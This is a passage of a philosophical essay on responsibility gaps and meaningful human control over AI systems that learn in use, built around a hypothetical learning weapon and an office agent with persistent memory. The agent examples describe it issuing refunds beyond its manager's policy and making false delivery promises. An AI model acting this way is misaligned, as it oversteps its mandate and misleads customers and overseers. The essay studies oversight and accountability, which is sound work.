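In the earlier example of monthly reviews, a weapon learned on day 12 to treat vehicles with long loads as towed artillery, and it destroyed six timber lorries before reviewers found the error on day 30. The drivers' families will ask who is responsible, meaning whom they can fairly blame. The reviewers approved a version that did not strike timber lorries. The engineers built a weapon that learns because the army wanted one. The officer who activated the weapon had received no report of any change. If none of these people is responsible for the strikes, it is hard to see how the approval amounted to control.

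### Matthias's argument from prediction

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles the matter. It tells the operator what the machine will do, and whoever then switches it on accepts responsibility for the result. If a candle sets fire to a house, its owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is, because candles are not supposed to explode. But no manual can describe what a machine will do after it has learned from events that its maker never saw. The argument runs as follows:

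1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do.
2. To control a machine in this sense, people must be able to predict what it will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on in response to its surroundings, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
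4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over what it does in that case.
5. Nobody can fairly blame either of them for it.

One of Matthias's examples closely resembles an agent with persistent memory. An imaginary Mars vehicle photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and consults these records when it sees similar ground. One day it drives into a hole, though no command from the operator on Earth caused this. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. The office agent's developer could say the same about the refund notes.

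Matthias does not conclude that people should give up such machines, because he thinks some tasks, such as planetary exploration and traffic control, are too complicated for fixed programs. He thinks people will have to find some legal and moral way to deal with the gap.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because whether people can predict an event depends on how they describe it. An engineer could have predicted that a weapon that revises its criteria for enemy vehicles might come to include some civilian ones, even though nobody could have predicted that this weapon would strike a timber lorry in its second week. If engineers had let 20 copies learn from old recordings, and three had begun to accept some kind of civilian vehicle as a target, an officer who fielded another copy would be accepting a risk of roughly 15 per cent that it would do the same.

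Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics of this kind do not help settle who is responsible, because they are no guarantee against errors. This seems wrong to me, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend cannot predict a collision and will usually avoid one, but is still to blame if it happens.

In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker of a lift that learns might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. The point is central to approval, because approving a system means deciding to let it into use despite its known dangers.

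### Sparrow's three candidates

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) similarly argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft had reasons for what it did. He considers three candidates for blame:

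- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns, it can also make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer sent the weapon into action, but its orders did not determine what it chose to attack.
- The machine cannot be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

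He concludes that using such weapons is wrong because either nobody is held responsible for the deaths or an officer takes the blame for a choice that someone or something else made.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that choose for reasons of their own. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that the same may be true of a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict its behaviour. The weapon that struck the timber lorries had no purposes of its own, so on this view the officer could still be responsible. But the comparison holds only if someone has tested the current version, because an artillery crew relies on knowing how widely its shells scatter, and the officer has no equivalent knowledge of a weapon that has learned since it was last tested.

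### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it means. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their definition on a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Their definition requires a system to meet two conditions adapted from this theory.

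The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the facts changed in a way that mattered to those people, the system's behaviour would have to change too. One example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

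The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person to account for it.

Neither condition requires a person to be close to the event or guarantees that they will act well. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot spare civilians, and still uses it for an unlawful attack, has full control and is fully to blame.

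The learning weapon stops meeting the tracking condition on day 12. The commander wants to destroy artillery because it is a military objective, but the weapon now responds to long loads, much as the classifier responded to snow. It still tracks the commander's reasons when it attacks tanks. Learning does not cause all such failures, since the frozen weapon that mistook tractors with metal frames for tanks had also stopped tracking its users' reasons.

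The tracing condition can fail earlier, while every strike is still lawful. On day 0 the reviewers had test results for the weapon they were approving. By day 5 it has learned from a hundred vehicles, and nobody knows exactly what it accepts as a target. If it is out of contact, nobody can find out. This would be true even if everything it had learned had made it safer. Testing the current version would restore some of the understanding, but it would show only how the weapon responds to the test images, not why.

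For the office agent, the relevant reasons are in the manager's refund policy. The first refund may have been just what the manager intended. But when the agent offered money to a customer who only wanted a tracking number, it was responding to the earlier five-star rating instead of the policy. The failure to track the manager's reasons therefore came weeks after the agent wrote its note.

It is harder to decide whether the agent still meets the tracing condition after six months. Matthias distinguishes older rule-based programs, whose stored facts people can read and correct, from neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from behaviour. An agent with notes combines the two. If it writes 30 notes every working day, it has almost 4,000 after six months, and a manager who spent 20 seconds on each could read them all in about 21 hours. She still would not know which notes the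 model will act on, or how. She is in a position to understand the agent only if she can also test it, for instance by comparing its answers with those of a copy from release day.

The second half of the tracing condition adds a difficulty, because the same person has to meet both halves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. The same can easily happen with an office agent. Its developer's engineers know that memory can change its behaviour, but regard each customer's notes as the customer's responsibility. The manager knows she will have to answer for the refunds, but assumes that the developer's tests cover the agent she is using.

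### Releasing a learner is a choice

Philosophers use the idea of tracing to explain why drunk drivers are responsible for accidents they are too drunk to avoid. The drivers were sober when they chose to drink, and they knew they would drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) apply the same reasoning to machines in *Artificial agents* and argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some accidents are nobody's fault, as when low sun dazzles a careful driver. In other cases, the people who made the machine's behaviour possible, such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators, are indirectly to blame.

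They also argue that the idea of a gap is incoherent because it supposes that blame is fitting although nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, but there cannot be a reason to do the impossible. This argument is unlikely to satisfy the families of the lorry drivers, who could still complain, without using the word "blame", that an army killed their relatives and nobody has to explain why. The point about indirect blame is more useful because it directs attention to what people knew when they released the machine.

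The comparison with drunk driving is imperfect because everyone knows what alcohol does to a driver, whereas the people who approve a learning system may have tested it carefully and found nothing wrong. They are to blame only if they knew, or should have known, that it could become dangerous. What they should have known changes as evidence accumulates. A few years ago, a developer could plausibly have been surprised that notes on harmless work made an agent refuse fewer harmful requests. Several research groups have published such results since 2025, so a developer who releases an agent with memory today has much less excuse for not checking for this effect.

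Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness. An engineer who sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is still to blame if it injures someone. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only where everyone took due care and nobody meant any harm. Königs does not rule out such gaps, but he asks those who believe in them to specify when a machine's autonomy would excuse behaviour that would otherwise deserve blame.

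He also doubts that a gap would matter much, because an army can spare civilians, or fail to, whether or not anyone is to blame for what its weapons do. It can also show respect for the dead in other ways, he argues, such as by building monuments. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that nobody who accepts that a responsibility gap is real can be indifferent to it. Monuments seem a poor substitute in the case of the timber lorries. The families have a practical interest in finding someone responsible, because that person would have to explain the error and could be made to correct it.

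Others reject the gap more directly. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) objects that the argument for the gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard disagrees with both those who would restrict AI because of the gap and those who hope to bridge it, since both assume the technology creates one.

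I think the critics are right that an earlier decision can make someone responsible for what a learning system does later. But if the people who made that decision knew the system would change, due care requires them to do more after it. Van den Hoven has argued that before pilots rely on a cockpit's automatic systems, they must check that the systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make such checks possible. For a learning weapon, the check has to be repeated. An army that tested the weapon perfectly at the start but never again would be careless, whatever the first tests showed.

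### What soldiers have that weapons lack

Soldiers also learn in combat, and no commander can predict everything they will do. Armies still treat commanders as in control of their units. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department centre for security studies, adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. It argues that an AI system may leave better records than a soldier's memory, and that these records help others hold the commander to account.

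Training makes soldiers' learning easier to foresee. A soldier who discovers that the enemy hides tanks under camouflage netting will look under netting more often, but will not conclude that a lorry full of timber is a tank. Soldiers know what a tank is and why they are allowed to attack it, so what they learn about netting has to fit with what they already know. A target recogniser has no such understanding, so it can make mistakes that no soldier would make, and its commander has little experience to help predict them.

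Shared norms give the commander other sources of warning. Soldiers can question an order, ask whether a doubtful vehicle is a target, or report a comrade who has become reckless. The commander can also ask them how they would treat a lorry at a checkpoint, and their answers will usually be some guide to what they would do. The weapon sent no query about the first timber lorry because nothing in its software marked the case as doubtful.

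The law makes commanders responsible for their soldiers' war crimes if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The soldiers are also responsible. The prospect of punishment gives them a motive to obey the law, and their liability means that someone other than the commander can answer for a crime. A weapon can neither commit a crime nor be punished, so a rule designed for commanders of people does not automatically apply to weapons.

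Sparrow thinks child soldiers are a closer comparison. They can make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He concludes that when children fight, nobody is responsible for the civilians they kill. Yet international law treats recruiting children under 15 as a war crime, however they later behave in battle. The adults who recruit them are guilty because of that earlier decision, and critics of the responsibility gap would treat someone who recklessly fields a learning weapon the same way.

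In some respects a weapon is easier to control than a soldier. Engineers can copy it, test it overnight on thousands of pictures of lorries, and restore last week's version if the results are bad, none of which a commander can do with a platoon. The comparison with soldiers therefore helps commanders of learning weapons only if they use these advantages. Soldiers bring their own understanding of the law to each new situation, and testing has to make up for a machine's lack of it.

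### Control at the point of use or over the whole life cycle

People who agree that an earlier decision can count as control still disagree about how much earlier it can be. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser to the ICRC, argues that the user must have control when the weapon is used, including during a specific attack. Human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute for this control in use", she writes, because the law requires judgements about particular circumstances, which designers and reviewers cannot know in advance. Defina adds that weapons may need to operate slowly enough for people to intervene. This view of control also underlies the ICRC's case against weapons that learn during an attack.

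On the opposing view, people control a weapon throughout its life, from design and testing to the planning of each mission. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the lawyer Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, even if nobody takes part in the final attack. Peter Asaro, by contrast, wants a human decision shortly before each attack. The ICRC's position is between these two, since a user who judges all the possible strikes when activating the weapon may do so hours before the last one.

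Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they object that following a procedure does not ensure that anyone understands the weapon. They list what a general would have to consider beforehand, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. For a weapon that learns in use, the general would also have to know what it has learned since its last review.

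The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contains elements of both views. It recommends human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon, but also a human assessment of legal obligations when forces operate it. Under the draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this throughout the weapon's life. That principle keeps people legally accountable, but it cannot give them the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

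Learning weakens each view when people rely on it alone. Control over the life cycle has to include new decisions after fielding, because the weapon gradually changes from the version its reviewers examined. An officer at the point of use also needs those decisions. She may know about the road, the weather and the civilians nearby, yet be unable to judge the attack because nobody has told her what the weapon now treats as artillery.

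### Liability without control

Being liable for a system means having to pay or answer for the harm it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a causal connection to the harm, whereas criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. Königs also separates compensation from blame, and suggests it might be fair to make people compensate a victim even when they are not to blame. The law can therefore make someone liable for a learning system even if nobody controls it.

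A state can be liable for what an autonomous weapon destroys even when nobody is controlling what it attacks. Suppose a state must compensate the owner of every civilian vehicle its autonomous weapons destroy, whoever was at fault. It pays for a timber lorry within two days, but on the third day the weapon destroys another, because the office that handles claims cannot know what the weapon has learned and has no authority to switch it off. Conversely, an engineer at the manufacturer who could stop the weapon's learning remotely would have some control over it but might owe the owners nothing.

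Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the state's problem a control gap. In their definition, a machine has a control gap if the control built into its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, so that it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. The people who make and regulate the machine have a duty to close the gap, and compensating the machine's victims does not fulfil that duty.

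Liability can encourage people to take control, since a state that keeps paying for lorries has a reason to find out why. But the strength of that incentive depends on how much they have to pay. The office agent that promised everyone delivery by Friday made an average of 180 false promises before a monthly review stopped it. If the company gives each disappointed customer a £5 voucher, it pays £900. If the review would cost £1,000 in staff time, the company saves money by cancelling it and sending vouchers, as long as the agent makes fewer than 200 false promises a month. The company would then accept liability for every promise while leaving the agent to decide what to promise.
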